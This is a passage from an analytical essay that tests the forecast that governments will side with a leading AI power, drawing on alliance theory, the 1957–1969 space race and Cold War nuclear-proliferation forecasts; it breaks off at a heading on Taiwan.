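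Classifying a decision as balancing or bandwagoning takes judgement. In May 1967 King Hussein of Jordan flew to Cairo and signed a defence pact with Nasser, whose radio stations had spent years calling for Hussein's overthrow. Hussein was bandwagoning if Egypt was the main threat to him, but balancing if Israel was. A scholar who expects balancing can often find a threat that makes a decision look like balancing, and Walt's broad definition of threat makes this easier.

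That definition has four components: a state's total power, its distance, its ability to attack, and how aggressive others believe it to be. Older balance-of-power theory was based only on strength, which does little to explain the Cold War alliances. Walt (1988) points out in *Testing theories of alliance formation* that the United States produced about 40% of the world's output in 1950 and the Soviet Union 13.5%. In the 1980s the American side still had more than three times the output of the Soviet side and nearly twice its population. If states allied against the strongest power, Turkey and West Germany should have joined the Soviet Union. Walt argues that they joined the United States because the Soviet Union was nearer and seemed more dangerous.

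Walt's 1988 article tests the theory on Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. The Iranian case bears directly on the belief that allies desert a great power when they doubt its promises. After the Second World War, British and American troops left Iran, but Soviet troops stayed in the north, where the province of Azerbaijan had a Soviet-backed rebel government. Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried to conciliate Moscow. He agreed to an oil deal, and in August 1946 he brought three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. He and the Shah also asked the American ambassador several times what help they could expect. The answers were cautious. In early October Dean Acheson, who would warn the cabinet about Greece the following year, told the ambassador that Iran was primarily responsible for its own independence.

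The Shah had the Tudeh ministers dismissed on 17 October anyway. Washington announced an arms sale eleven days later, and Iranian troops then retook Azerbaijan. Iran had turned against the Soviet Union before it had any firm American commitment. In 1949 the Shah told President Truman that his country had "always fought Russia with her bare hands".

Several historians think that the ambassador's private encouragement was decisive, so the case does not show that American support was irrelevant. Walt answers that Qavam was already considering a change of policy in September because conciliation had failed. Soviet troops had also left Iran in May, which made defiance less dangerous. The case suggests only that a threatened government may resist with much less reassurance than people who stress credibility suppose.

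#### When states give way

Walt does not claim that states always balance. He names three conditions that make bandwagoning more likely:

- The state is too weak to affect the outcome.
- It has no credible allies.
- The war is nearly over, and the winner is clear.

Other scholars explain alignment by conditions inside the state. According to Schweller, Deborah Larson argues that joining a great power can help a weak government keep its authority by ending foreign subversion and bringing in economic aid. Steven David argues that insecure rulers in poor countries may side with a hostile power to deal with a more dangerous enemy at home. Schweller defends Walt against both arguments because such governments are weak in Walt's sense, and Walt already predicts that weak states will bandwagon.

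These conditions help indicate where a technology cascade might start. A small state with one possible supplier resembles Walt's weak state without allies, though dependence on a supplier is a milder problem than fear of invasion. The third condition depends on what governments believe as much as on the facts. If they think the contest is over, more of them will join the apparent winner, so a leader gains by persuading them that it has won.

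Walt also tested whether a great power can buy allegiance. He concluded that foreign aid by itself is not a powerful cause of alignment and gives the donor little leverage except under very unusual conditions. Egypt's armed forces, for example, depended on Soviet weapons, yet President Anwar Sadat expelled most of his Soviet military advisers in 1972 and moved to the American side over the next few years. The Egyptians had trouble finding spare parts, but this did not stop the realignment. The forecast that countries running on Chinese AI will end up under Chinese influence assumes that dependence will give China more leverage than it gave the Soviet Union in Egypt. It may, because an army uses most of its weapons only in war, while a ministry would use its software every day.

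### Joining for gain

Schweller accepts much of Walt's evidence but disputes what it proves. By Walt's definitions, a state can balance or bandwagon only if it faces a serious external threat, and every state in the regions he studied faced one. His cases therefore show how states choose allies when they are threatened, but not how often states join the stronger side because they expect to gain from it.

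Schweller therefore returns to the broader meaning of bandwagoning that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz used when he introduced the word to international relations theory in 1979. The change of definition reverses how some famous cases are classified, so two scholars can agree on what happened and still report opposite results. West Germany, for example, balanced in Walt's sense because it allied against the more threatening power, but bandwagoned in Waltz's sense because it joined the stronger coalition.

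Schweller also argues that the motives differ. States balance to keep what they have, which takes a lot of resources, and bandwagon to gain something more, which usually takes few. He gives many examples of leaders who attracted followers with rewards. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and some territory, and paid subsidies to several German princes. Napoleon gave Bavaria and other middle-sized German states territory taken from the smallest ones, and the states that gained land joined him willingly.

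He sorts the followers into four types.

| Type | Why states join | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jackal | To share what an expanding power seizes | Italy joins Germany's war against France in 1940 |
| Piling on | To claim a reward, or avoid punishment, once the winner is clear | Turkey declares war on Germany and Japan in February 1945, in time to attend the founding conference of the United Nations |
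| Wave of the future | They believe that one side represents what is coming | Poorer countries choose communism during the Cold War |
| Contagion, or domino | An outside event starts a chain among closely linked states | Arab governments seek agreements with Israel after its 1993 accord with the Palestinians |

The last example shows the risk of identifying dominoes before they fall. Schweller wrote in 1994 that Jordan, Syria and Lebanon were reportedly all seeking agreements with Israel like the Palestinian one. Jordan made peace that October, but Syria and Lebanon still had not done so thirty years later.

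#### The wave of the future

The third type is the closest to the claim about AI. These states follow the side that seems to be ahead because they expect to do better with it, without being afraid of it or paid by it. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan worried that some of communism's supporters had joined because they took it for "the movement of the future" and wanted to be aboard early. Schweller claims that the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, brought more states to the Soviet side than Soviet military pressure ever could.

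Japan's alliance with Germany and Italy in 1940 shows how a state can quickly move to join the stronger side. The German victories that spring revived pro-German feeling in Japan and strengthened the officials who favoured an alliance. They also left the French and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia exposed, which gave Japan territory to seize. A slogan of the time was "Don't miss the bus". Admiration for a winner and hope of gain both favoured the alliance, and it is hard to say how much influence either would have had alone.

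States that join a side because they expect it to win may also leave when their expectations change. Schweller notes that states around the world later gave up communism for liberal democracy, which had become the newest wave. Walt makes a similar point about empires. If success attracts followers, each conquest makes the next one easier, but a minor setback can start a series of defections. Likewise, a government that chose an AI supplier because it looked like the future has a reason to leave when another supplier looks that way. The leader can count on such followers only if switching is difficult.

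Schweller argues that bandwagoning is more common than Walt suggests. He supports this with examples but does not count the states that could have joined a rising power but did not. This is a serious gap, because European history is long enough to contain examples of almost any behaviour.

His own cases also include leaders who destroyed their coalitions. Napoleon attacked or humiliated several states that had tried to work with him, and Hitler invaded the Soviet Union while the two countries had a pact. Scholars still disagree about how to classify the response to Napoleon. Whiteneck's *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* describes work arguing that Europe failed to balance against him until his defeat in Russia in 1812. Even if that is right, the bandwagon ended with most of Europe at war with Napoleon.

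### Dominant armies and dominant navies

Walt and Schweller disagree partly about which states to study. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson studied only great powers. They examined coalitions over five centuries and found that how great powers respond to the leading state depends on what makes that state strong.

Great powers often formed coalitions against the dominant land power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power in the wider world. When one state held a larger share of the world's sea power, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against it. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

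The earlier paper *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) reports that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker. Even in Europe, then, a state could hold a moderate lead on land or a commanding lead at sea without provoking a coalition.

The explanation is that armies and navies can do different things. A large army can cross a border, occupy territory and replace a government. A navy mostly protects trade, and the state that owns it usually wants markets. Levy and Thompson name the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States since then as sea powers that also led the world economy. Other countries may resent such a state's terms of trade, but they resent invasion much more. They may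 also want its protection against a nearby land power, or access to the economic system it runs.

This finding is encouraging for an AI leader that resembles Britain. However, David Blagden challenged the argument in the same journal in 2011, and Levy and Thompson replied. Applying the finding to AI also raises at least three difficulties.

The evidence covers five centuries, but only a handful of states led at sea in that time, so much of the pattern may reflect the circumstances of Britain and the United States. For example, the American alliances of the Cold War formed in large part because states feared the Soviet army.

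States can also resist a stronger state without forming alliances. Germany began building a battle fleet against Britain in 1898, years before the two countries fought. A count of coalitions would leave out that fleet, just as a count of AI partnerships would leave out a government that signs one but quietly pays for its own models.

The main difficulty is that the finding concerns only great powers. Britain did not try to conquer France in the nineteenth century, but it ruled India and occupied Egypt. Levy and Thompson themselves claim only that sea powers respect the sovereignty of other leading powers in more developed areas. Most potential buyers of American or Chinese AI are not great powers, and dominant sea powers once ruled many of them as colonies.

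### Comparing an AI leader with a land power or a sea power

The commercial side of AI resembles sea power, because a company that sells chips or models abroad wants customers, and a customer keeps its territory and government. *By Land or by Sea* (2025), an essay on continental and maritime powers, argues that the Industrial Revolution made it far easier to gain power through industry and trade than through wars that destroy wealth. On this view, a leader with a valuable product has little reason to frighten its buyers.

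Advanced AI also resembles naval power in its costs. *Sea Power*, an economic study using data on more than two dozen navies from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, explains why a few states hold most of the world's naval strength. Navies have high fixed costs, which a state must pay before it gets any benefit. Advanced AI also requires huge spending on chips and data centres before the first customer arrives, so most countries will buy it from someone else whether or not they trust the seller. But the study also finds that sea power moves in cycles, with periods of intense arms competition. If AI follows that pattern, a leader may attract customers for a while and still lose its place.

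The argument for comparing AI with land power is that AI could threaten a state's "territorial and constitutional integrity", the threat that Levy and Thompson put first. Unlike a foreign navy, which stays offshore, an AI system that handles tax records or advises ministers operates inside the state, and its supplier might be able to read, alter or withdraw it. Amodei's proposal also gives the leading coalition military superiority, which it would use to press its adversaries to accept its terms. Chinese leaders would see such a coalition as more like Napoleon's army than the Dutch merchant fleet.

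A leading sea power can also frighten neutral states by cutting off their trade. In 1780, while Britain was fighting the Americans, the French and the Spanish, its navy was stopping neutral ships. Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed the League of Armed Neutrality to protect their merchants and keep trading with both sides, without joining Britain's enemies. Their response is probably the best historical model for how third countries might react to strict limits on chip sales.

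The right comparison therefore depends partly on how the leading state behaves and partly on where the buyer is. China has land borders with fourteen countries and territorial disputes with several neighbours, including India. India and Japan already fear China, and a lead in AI would make it stronger. Governments in Africa and South America have no reason to expect a Chinese invasion and may see China mainly as a distant supplier with good prices. Walt's theory and Levy and Thompson's both suggest that a cascade towards China would meet most resistance close to China. The sea-power comparison fits the United States better, but it becomes less apt each time Washington uses its position to coerce a customer.

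### 1989 and the measured rate of contagion

Alliance counts show which side states chose, but not whether one state's choice changed the next one's. The collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe is the best case of that kind of influence. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, called the upheavals of 1989 "the only widespread domino effect on record", in a passage Schweller quotes.

In June 1989 the Polish opposition won nearly every seat it could contest in a partly free election, and by September it led the government. That month Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands left for the West. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Bulgaria's longtime leader lost power the next day, mass protests ended one-party rule in Czechoslovakia within weeks, and Romanians overthrew their dictator just before Christmas.

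Some of this was clearly contagion. The open Hungarian border put direct pressure on the East German government, and crowds in Prague had seen what happened in Berlin. But the events also had a common cause. Soviet troops had crushed reform in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that they would not do so again. All these governments had depended on Soviet protection, and they lost it at the same time. This resembled the common shock that Sherman Kent's board had expected in Asia in 1964, but it was severe.

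Van Evera's "only" is too strong. In 1848 a revolution in Paris helped set off others in Vienna, Berlin, Milan and many smaller cities within weeks, although most of the old rulers recovered. Schweller adds the decolonisation of the 1950s and 1960s as another example. After Van Evera wrote, the Arab uprisings that began in Tunisia brought down four rulers in little more than a year. Cascades do happen, though rarely, and the clearest ones involve people following others' example and revolting against their own rulers. None of these cases involved governments siding with a foreign power because it was strong.

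#### How much passes to the neighbours

Famous episodes tell us little about the usual case. To measure that, Leeson and Dean, in *The Democratic Domino Theory* (2009), used data on more than 130 countries between 1850 and 2000. Their measure of democracy runs from −10 for total autocracy to +10 for total democracy. They calculated how much each country's score changed over four-year periods and compared this with the average change among the countries on its borders. In simplified form, their main model is:

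change in a country = *r* × average change among its neighbours + other causes

Here *r* is the share that a country picks up from its neighbours, where 0 means no influence and 1 means a complete match. The usual estimate was about 0.11. In the longest sample, it fell to between 0.01 and 0.05 once the model allowed for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected the whole world at once.

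Leeson and Dean illustrate the size of the effect by supposing that American democracy had fallen from 10 to 3 on the scale, which was then Iran's score. Canada has only one neighbour, so it would lose 0.11 × 7, or about 0.8 points. Mexico would lose less than 0.3, because it also borders Guatemala and Belize, so the United States counts for a third of its neighbourhood.

A domino forecast requires a change to keep spreading from country to country. If each country in a row responds only to the one before it, and takes on a share *r* of that country's change, the share of the original change that arrives is *r* after one step, *r*² after two and *r*³ after three. Assuming that each country responds to only one other favours the theory, because most countries have several neighbours.

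| Rate at each step | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 11% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.13% |
| 17% | 17% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 33% | 33% | 11% | 3.6% |

At the usual rate, a 10-point rise in one country produces a rise of 1.1 points in its neighbour, 0.12 in the next country and 0.013 in the third. If each country has three neighbours and only one of them changes, the figures drop to 0.37, 0.013 and 0.0005. The 17% row uses the highest of Leeson and Dean's main estimates. The 33% row comes from a check in which they left out island states for the period after 1951. That figure fell to between 12% and 18% when they allowed for differences between countries and for worldwide events.

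Neighbours also influence each other in return, but this adds little. If every country received an independent push of one point, these mutual effects would raise the final change to 1/(1 − 0.11), or about 1.12 points. *Comparing the Spread of Capitalism and Democracy* applies the same method to economic systems and finds about the same modest rate.

The 11% estimate may be too high, because neighbouring countries often change together for a shared reason, as in 1989, and the model removes worldwide shocks more fully than regional ones. The average may also hide the cases that matter most. If nothing passed between neighbours on eight occasions and the entire change passed on the ninth, the average would still be 11%. Granovetter's model produces this pattern, with long quiet periods and an occasional large cascade.

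Other researchers give influence from abroad a larger role. Brinks and Coppedge, in *Diffusion is No Illusion*, find strong evidence that countries become more like their immediate neighbours over time. They also find that countries within the American sphere of influence became more democratic relative to their peers during the wave of democratisation that began in the 1970s. A strong patron may therefore influence countries that share no border with it or with each other, which is closer to what AI forecasters have in mind. But these countries were already in the American sphere, so the result shows how a patron can change its existing clients without explaining how it gains new ones.

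### What the counts settle

The counts show that strength alone neither drives other states away nor draws them in. The United States assembled the larger coalition in the Cold War despite its strength, while coalitions against Europe's dominant land powers were not rare. A forecast about AI therefore has to account for which states feel threatened by the leader, which expect to gain and which have another supplier.

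How often states follow a leader they do not fear is still unknown. Walt's method excludes such states, and Schweller describes them without counting them. Levy and Thompson come closest to measuring this, but their evidence is about great powers and military alliances. Leeson and Dean measure changes of regime and explicitly leave out alignment with the superpowers, so their 11% figure is not a sound basis for forecasting which country's chips a government will buy.

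Alliance counts also tend to miss states that hedge. All 86 decisions in Walt's count were decisions to join an alliance, so it largely omits governments that stayed out or took help from both superpowers without committing to either. In a technology market, such governments may be the majority. A fair test would start from every state that had the chance to follow a technological leader, and would count those that admired the leader but did not follow it.

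## The space race, 1957 to 1969: would nations side with the technological leader?

The space race comes close to such a test, because people around the world watched it and the apparent leader changed. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit, and on 12 April 1961 it launched Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space. In July 1969 American astronauts walked on the Moon. If states side with the technological leader, some should have moved closer to the Soviet Union after 1957 and closer to the United States after 1969.

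### Johnson's forecast and the decision to go to the Moon

Eight days after Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". A CIA-backed invasion of Cuba was collapsing at the Bay of Pigs at the time. Undark (2020) quotes the historian Teasel Muir-Harmony, who calls Gagarin's flight and the failed invasion the "one-two punch" that prepared the way for Project Apollo, the Moon programme.

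Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, replied on 28 April that other nations "will tend to align themselves" with the country they expect to be the world leader, whatever they think of American ideals. He wrote that they increasingly judged leadership by dramatic feats in space. He warned that unless the United States made a strong effort, the Soviet lead in influence "over men's minds" would soon be too large to overcome.

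This is a forecast of "wave of the future" bandwagoning. Johnson named no country that was about to side with the technological leader, and the advisers he listed were generals, rocket engineers, budget officials and businessmen, not diplomats. He had made the same forecast as a senator after Sputnik, when it also suited him politically. One of his aides thought the space issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water" (Barnhart, 2022, *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*).

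The United States chose a Moon landing for engineering reasons. Wernher von Braun, who ran the space agency NASA's rocket centre, told Johnson that the Soviet Union could orbit a small laboratory, or send one man around the Moon, with a rocket it already had. A landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful, which neither country had, so the Americans would start almost level with the Soviets. Johnson told senators on 3 May that the faster programme would raise ten-year spending from about $22 billion to $33 billion. Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May.

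Johnson's forecast probably strengthened a decision that Kennedy was already close to making, since Kennedy's question assumed that a spectacular win was worth having. Johnson mainly contributed political support, and American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* describes how he won over senators, businessmen and officials. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, added the diplomatic argument that inaction might mislead uncommitted countries about "the direction in which power is moving". National pride mattered too. Erickson (1997), in *The Evolution of the NASA-DoD Relationship from Sputnik to the Lunar Landing*, notes that Vernon Van Dyke, an early scholar of the space programme, thought it a stronger motive than prestige abroad.

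President Eisenhower had faced much the same evidence but resisted a race for space achievements, which he called "unnecessary, wasteful". He knew that Sputnik had not changed the military balance. By 1960, however, he had approved a policy that explicitly aimed to demonstrate American superiority in space.

### What the opinion surveys found

In Barnhart's definition, a state has prestige if everyone thinks that everyone else thinks it has some admired quality. A government aligns with a patron by signing a treaty with it, hosting its bases, buying its weapons or voting with it. Alignment is harder to change than opinions about who leads in rocketry, which can shift overnight, because a government that changes sides may lose its protector, its spare parts and its loans.

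The United States Information Agency, the government's overseas publicity service, tracked foreign opinion throughout the race. Its report *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), published less than two weeks after Sputnik, describes a severe blow to American prestige and allied worry about the military balance. It adds that near-hysteria in the United States made friendly countries more anxious.

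By July 1959 the shock had partly worn off. The United States Information Agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) is a general assessment, with few poll figures, and it found large regional differences:

- Western Europeans thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space but still trusted American technology more in general.
- Latin Americans and most Africans with an opinion rated the two about equal in space, which for Africans was a large upward revision of their view of Soviet society.
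- Indians seemed convinced that the Soviet Union was now the world's scientific leader.
- Soviet achievements also made the stronger impression in Pakistan and Afghanistan, though the agency could not tell how deep it went.

In 1960, according to Barnhart, 59% of the French expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science by 1970, and only 18% expected the United States to. In Britain, 48% expected the Soviet Union to lead.

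Gagarin's flight widened the gap. In October 1961, the agency sent the White House a survey so embarrassing that only two other government bodies received it. In Britain, 78% of people thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space and 7% thought the United States was. The figures were 80% to 2% in France, 67% to 12% in West Germany and 62% to 11% in Italy.

Apollo 11 reversed this. The United States Information Agency's *Effect of the Moon Landing on Opinions in Six Countries* (1969) compares interviews conducted in Britain, France, India, Japan, the Philippines and Venezuela shortly before the flight and within three weeks after the landing. American standing in science and space rose considerably. At least 80% of respondents in every country were impressed to some degree, and the share of French respondents who considered a Moon landing important rose from 47% to 71%.

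General opinion of the United States changed much less. It improved considerably in France but barely in Britain, Japan and the Philippines, and the interviewers did not ask about it in India or Venezuela. About half of all respondents thought that the Americans should spend more time and money on problems on Earth. Outside Britain and France, the samples covered only capital cities or, in India, literate people in four large cities.

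The Moon landing in 1969 did not protect America's reputation from an unpopular war. After American troops entered Cambodia in 1970, the United States Information Agency's *Report Prepared in Research Service, Office of Research and Assessment* (1970) linked large losses of confidence in the United States to disapproval of the operation. People who already disliked American policy were more likely to disapprove, so the link does not prove that the operation caused the whole loss.

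### Did governments change sides?

The best evidence that publics were considering a change of alignment comes from France, where, by Barnhart's account, support for neutrality rose from 39% to 57% in the year to October 1958. In the same year, the war in Algeria brought down the French political system and returned Charles de Gaulle to power. In 1966 de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command, though not from the alliance, partly because he doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris now that Soviet missiles could reach them. Sputnik had drawn attention to those missiles, so it may have contributed to the withdrawal by raising fears for French security rather than by winning admiration. France stayed outside the command for four decades after Apollo 11, although the landing improved America's general image more there than in any other country.

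Other allies moved closer to the United States while their people thought it was losing. Britain signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington in 1958 and let American missile submarines use a Scottish base from early 1961. Italy and Turkey agreed in 1959 to host American nuclear missiles. Pakistan, where Soviet space feats had made such an impression, leased the Americans an intelligence base near Peshawar in 1959. Barnhart reports that Sputnik embarrassed Iranian officials so much that they found it hard to discuss with Americans, but Iran signed a defence agreement with the United States in March 1959. These agreements look like balancing. The Information Agency had found that people everywhere treated space achievements as a sign of military strength, and a stronger Soviet Union gave its neighbours more reason to want American protection.

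In India, admiration for a superpower's science did not lead to alignment with it. India rated Soviet science first in the world but remained non-aligned, and when China attacked in 1962, it asked Washington for arms and air support. The Moon landing raised American scientific standing among educated Indians, but two years later, in August 1971, India signed a friendship treaty with Moscow. India's conflicts with China and Pakistan explain both the request and the treaty far better than the superpowers' achievements in space do.

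Votes at the United Nations give the forecast a little more support. Each year the United States asked the General Assembly to postpone the question of whether Beijing or Taiwan should hold China's seat. It won by about 20 votes in September 1957, just before Sputnik, by 16 in 1958 and by only 8 in 1960. Most of the decline came in 1960, when sixteen newly independent African states joined and most of them abstained. Because these states had never been on the American side, their abstentions were a way to avoid choosing rather than a defection. American support did not recover after Apollo. The Assembly refused to seat Beijing by 56 votes to 48 in November 1969, produced a narrow majority for seating it in 1970 and admitted it by 76 to 35 in 1971, though by then Nixon was seeking better relations with China.

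#### Sputnik's supposed dominoes

Schweller's claim that Sputnik won Moscow more states than military pressure did can hardly be right if taken literally, since the Red Army had put communist governments in power across much of Eastern Europe. It is more reasonable for countries beyond the army's reach, where Soviet threats had often backfired, as in Iran. Egypt is not an example, because it arranged its first large purchase of Soviet-bloc arms in 1955, two years before Sputnik. These four states are better candidates.

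| State | Move towards Moscow | Other causes | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Left a pro-Western alliance in 1959 and bought Soviet arms | Army officers had overthrown a pro-British monarchy in 1958 | New rulers persecuted the communists in 1963 |
| Guinea | Accepted Soviet-bloc aid and arms from 1959 | France had abruptly withdrawn its staff and money when Guinea chose independence | Expelled the Soviet ambassador in December 1961 |
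| Cuba | Signed a Soviet trade deal in 1960, then took Soviet arms | Fidel Castro's government was fighting Washington over land, oil and sugar | Remained a Soviet ally |
| Indonesia | Bought Soviet arms on a large scale in 1960 and 1961 | It wanted to take western New Guinea from the Dutch, and the CIA had helped rebels against it in 1958 | The army turned to the West after 1965 |

Each government had a quarrel with a Western power and needed a supplier that would take its side. Guinea expelled the Soviet ambassador eight months after Gagarin's flight, when Soviet prestige was near its peak. Cuba is the strongest case for Schweller. In July 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hinted that he might defend the island with rockets, and Sputnik had made such a promise easier to believe. But that argument is about protection, which Castro would have needed even without Sputnik.

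The Soviet Union also lost partners in these years, including China, the world's most populous country. Mao Zedong, visiting Moscow in November 1957, cited the Sputnik satellites as evidence that the East was now stronger than the West. But by 1960 he was quarrelling openly with Khrushchev, who withdrew Soviet technical advisers from China. Albania broke with Moscow in 1961.

### The case that prestige mattered

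Johnson's defenders can argue that his forecast prevented its own fulfilment, because Washington responded and uncommitted governments had no reason to give up on the United States. Barnhart points out that the mere announcement of Apollo signalled confidence, years before any rocket flew. The long delay weakens this defence. James Webb, the head of NASA, told senators in May 1961 that the Soviet Union would stay ahead until 1967 or 1968. If admiration for a leader moved governments quickly, those years should have produced several defections that were hard to explain otherwise. The defence would be much stronger if cabinet papers from Delhi, Accra or Jakarta gave Apollo as a reason for waiting.

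Sputnik may also have done more to embolden the Soviet Union than to win it followers. Lehman argues in *Sputnik Like Events* that the early image of Soviet superiority survived a run of American successes until the Moon landings, and that costly American efforts to undo the damage did not stop Soviet "dangerous adventures". Khrushchev boasted constantly about his rockets, and in November 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave Berlin. He may have thought that the world's new respect for Soviet power gave him an opening. But the allies stayed in Berlin, so Soviet prestige raised the danger of war without dividing the alliance.

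Historians of space diplomacy argue instead that a list of treaties misses much of what Apollo did. Muir-Harmony, in *Project Apollo, Cold War diplomacy and the American framing of global interdependence*, treats foreign relations as the programme's "main theater". In her account, American officials wanted more than prestige and used Apollo to promote an idea of global unity and progress under American scientific leadership. In *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency*, Shakespeare told Nixon of church bells in Latin America and reindeer herders in Lapland who followed the Apollo 11 flight by radio. Days after the astronauts returned, large crowds welcomed Nixon to Romania, the first communist country to receive an American president on a state visit.

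Such goodwill can make a visit easier or a request harder to refuse, effects that would not appear in a count of alliances. But Romania had been asserting its independence from Moscow for years before the landing, and it stayed in the Soviet alliance afterwards. Barnhart cites the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, who regards prestige as an illusion with little effect on international influence. She leaves open how long the effect of a feat like Apollo lasts.

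### The satellites other countries could use

Many countries did join one American-led space project, Intelsat, a satellite network for telephone calls and television. In April 1961 NASA's deputy administrator, Dryden, urged Johnson in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* to exploit the American lead in communications satellites. He wrote that they were less dramatic than a manned flight but would directly benefit people throughout the world. Eleven countries signed the agreement that created Intelsat in August 1964, and more than sixty belonged by the time it carried pictures of the Moon landing. The Soviet equivalent, Intersputnik, started in 1971 with nine members.

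Governments joined Intelsat because it offered a service they wanted, and membership did not oblige them to support American foreign policy. Some also disliked depending on Intelsat. France and West Germany were members, but they built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, and asked the United States to launch it. Washington would do so only if they agreed not to use the satellite to compete commercially with Intelsat. The dispute strengthened the French case for an independent European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

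## Nuclear weapons: forecasts that one new bomb would lead to many

France tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested theirs, and American officials feared that many other countries would follow. In the cascade they feared, each new bomb would frighten or impress other governments into building their own. States would largely be balancing against each other rather than siding with a leader.

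### Kennedy's numbers and later warnings

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether, after years of failed talks, he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy answered that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons.

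Later official warnings were vaguer. In January 1965 a committee that President Johnson had set up after China's first nuclear test wrote that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return" in controlling the spread of nuclear weapons. In February 2003 George Tenet, the CIA's director, told a Senate committee that the domino theory of the 21st century "may well be nuclear", because countries might seek the bomb if they saw their neighbours and rivals doing so. In December 2004 a United Nations panel warned that controls on the spread of nuclear weapons might erode beyond repair, which could result in a "cascade of proliferation".

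| Forecast | What it predicted | Nuclear-armed states at that date | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963 | 10 by 1970 | 6 | 9 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 or 20 by 1975 | 7 at most | 9 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 to 25 at some time in the 1970s | 8 at most | 9 |
| Johnson's committee, 1965 | Spread soon beyond control | No date given; 5 at the time | 9 |
| Tenet, 2003 | Rivals and neighbours imitate one another | No date given; 8 or 9 at the time | 9 |
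| UN panel, 2004 | A possible cascade | No date given; 8 or 9 at the time | 9 |

These counts include Israel, which has never announced its weapons but probably had them by 1967. They also include India from its first test in 1974, although it had no usable arsenal until much later. South Africa built its first device around 1979 and later dismantled its bombs. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues counted nine nuclear states in *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), and no other state has acquired nuclear weapons since.

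Kennedy's forecast was wrong by the dates he gave, though its defenders sometimes disregard them. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Michael O'Hanlon and Bruce Riedel of the Brookings Institution wrote that the forecast "may wind up just being premature, not wrong", as quoted by the History News Network. North Korea's 2006 bomb test was the kind of trigger that Tenet described, but twenty years later neither South Korea nor Japan has a bomb.

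In *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Yusuf surveyed American intelligence estimates and expert forecasts and found that they mostly predicted more new nuclear states, and sooner, than appeared. Independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. Forecasters named every country that did build the bomb, but they also named many that did not. Yusuf attributes much of the early error to a focus on which countries had the technology rather than which ones wanted the weapon.

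Some estimates from before Kennedy's warning were more accurate. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller, 2015) quotes a 1957 estimate that a Swedish bomb "would not necessarily spark" programmes elsewhere in Western Europe. According to another estimate, from September 1960, only France and China showed signs of weapons programmes, and West Germany, Sweden, Japan and India were unlikely to start one within several years. It missed Israel, whose secret reactor became public that December.

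The most common forecast since then concerns Iran. A think-tank report excerpted in The Iran Primer's *Iran Nuke May Not Trigger Arms Race* described the conventional wisdom that an Iranian bomb would set off an inevitable cascade across the Middle East, starting with Saudi Arabia, but argued that this was probably wrong. The Saudi crown prince gave the forecast some support in 2018 when he vowed to match an Iranian bomb, according to the French research institute Ifri (2025). No Iranian bomb has appeared, so the forecast remains untested. But Israel has been the region's only nuclear state since the 1960s, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that its bomb set off no chain reaction, although rivals surround the country.

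### China's test and its neighbours

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Miller argues that this test was more likely to start a chain of new nuclear states than the Soviet, British and French tests were, because it brought the bomb to a region that had none and suggested that a poor country could build one.

#### India

India had lost a border war to China two years before China's first nuclear test in 1964. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, let the country's atomic scientists begin work on a nuclear explosive, officially for peaceful purposes. India also asked the existing nuclear powers for protection but never got a guarantee it considered adequate. Shastri and the scientist leading the effort, Homi Bhabha, both died in January 1966, and Bhabha's successor stopped the work. It later resumed, and India exploded a device in May 1974. India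 did not build deliverable weapons until the late 1980s and did not declare itself a nuclear power until 1998.

Pakistan came next, though its programme began before India's first nuclear test. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto launched it in January 1972, weeks after India had defeated Pakistan in a conventional war and helped East Pakistan become Bangladesh. India's 1974 test made the programme more urgent. In May 1998 Pakistan tested bombs about two weeks after a new round of Indian tests. The sequence from China to India to Pakistan is the strongest evidence for nuclear dominoes, but it took 34 years.

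#### Taiwan

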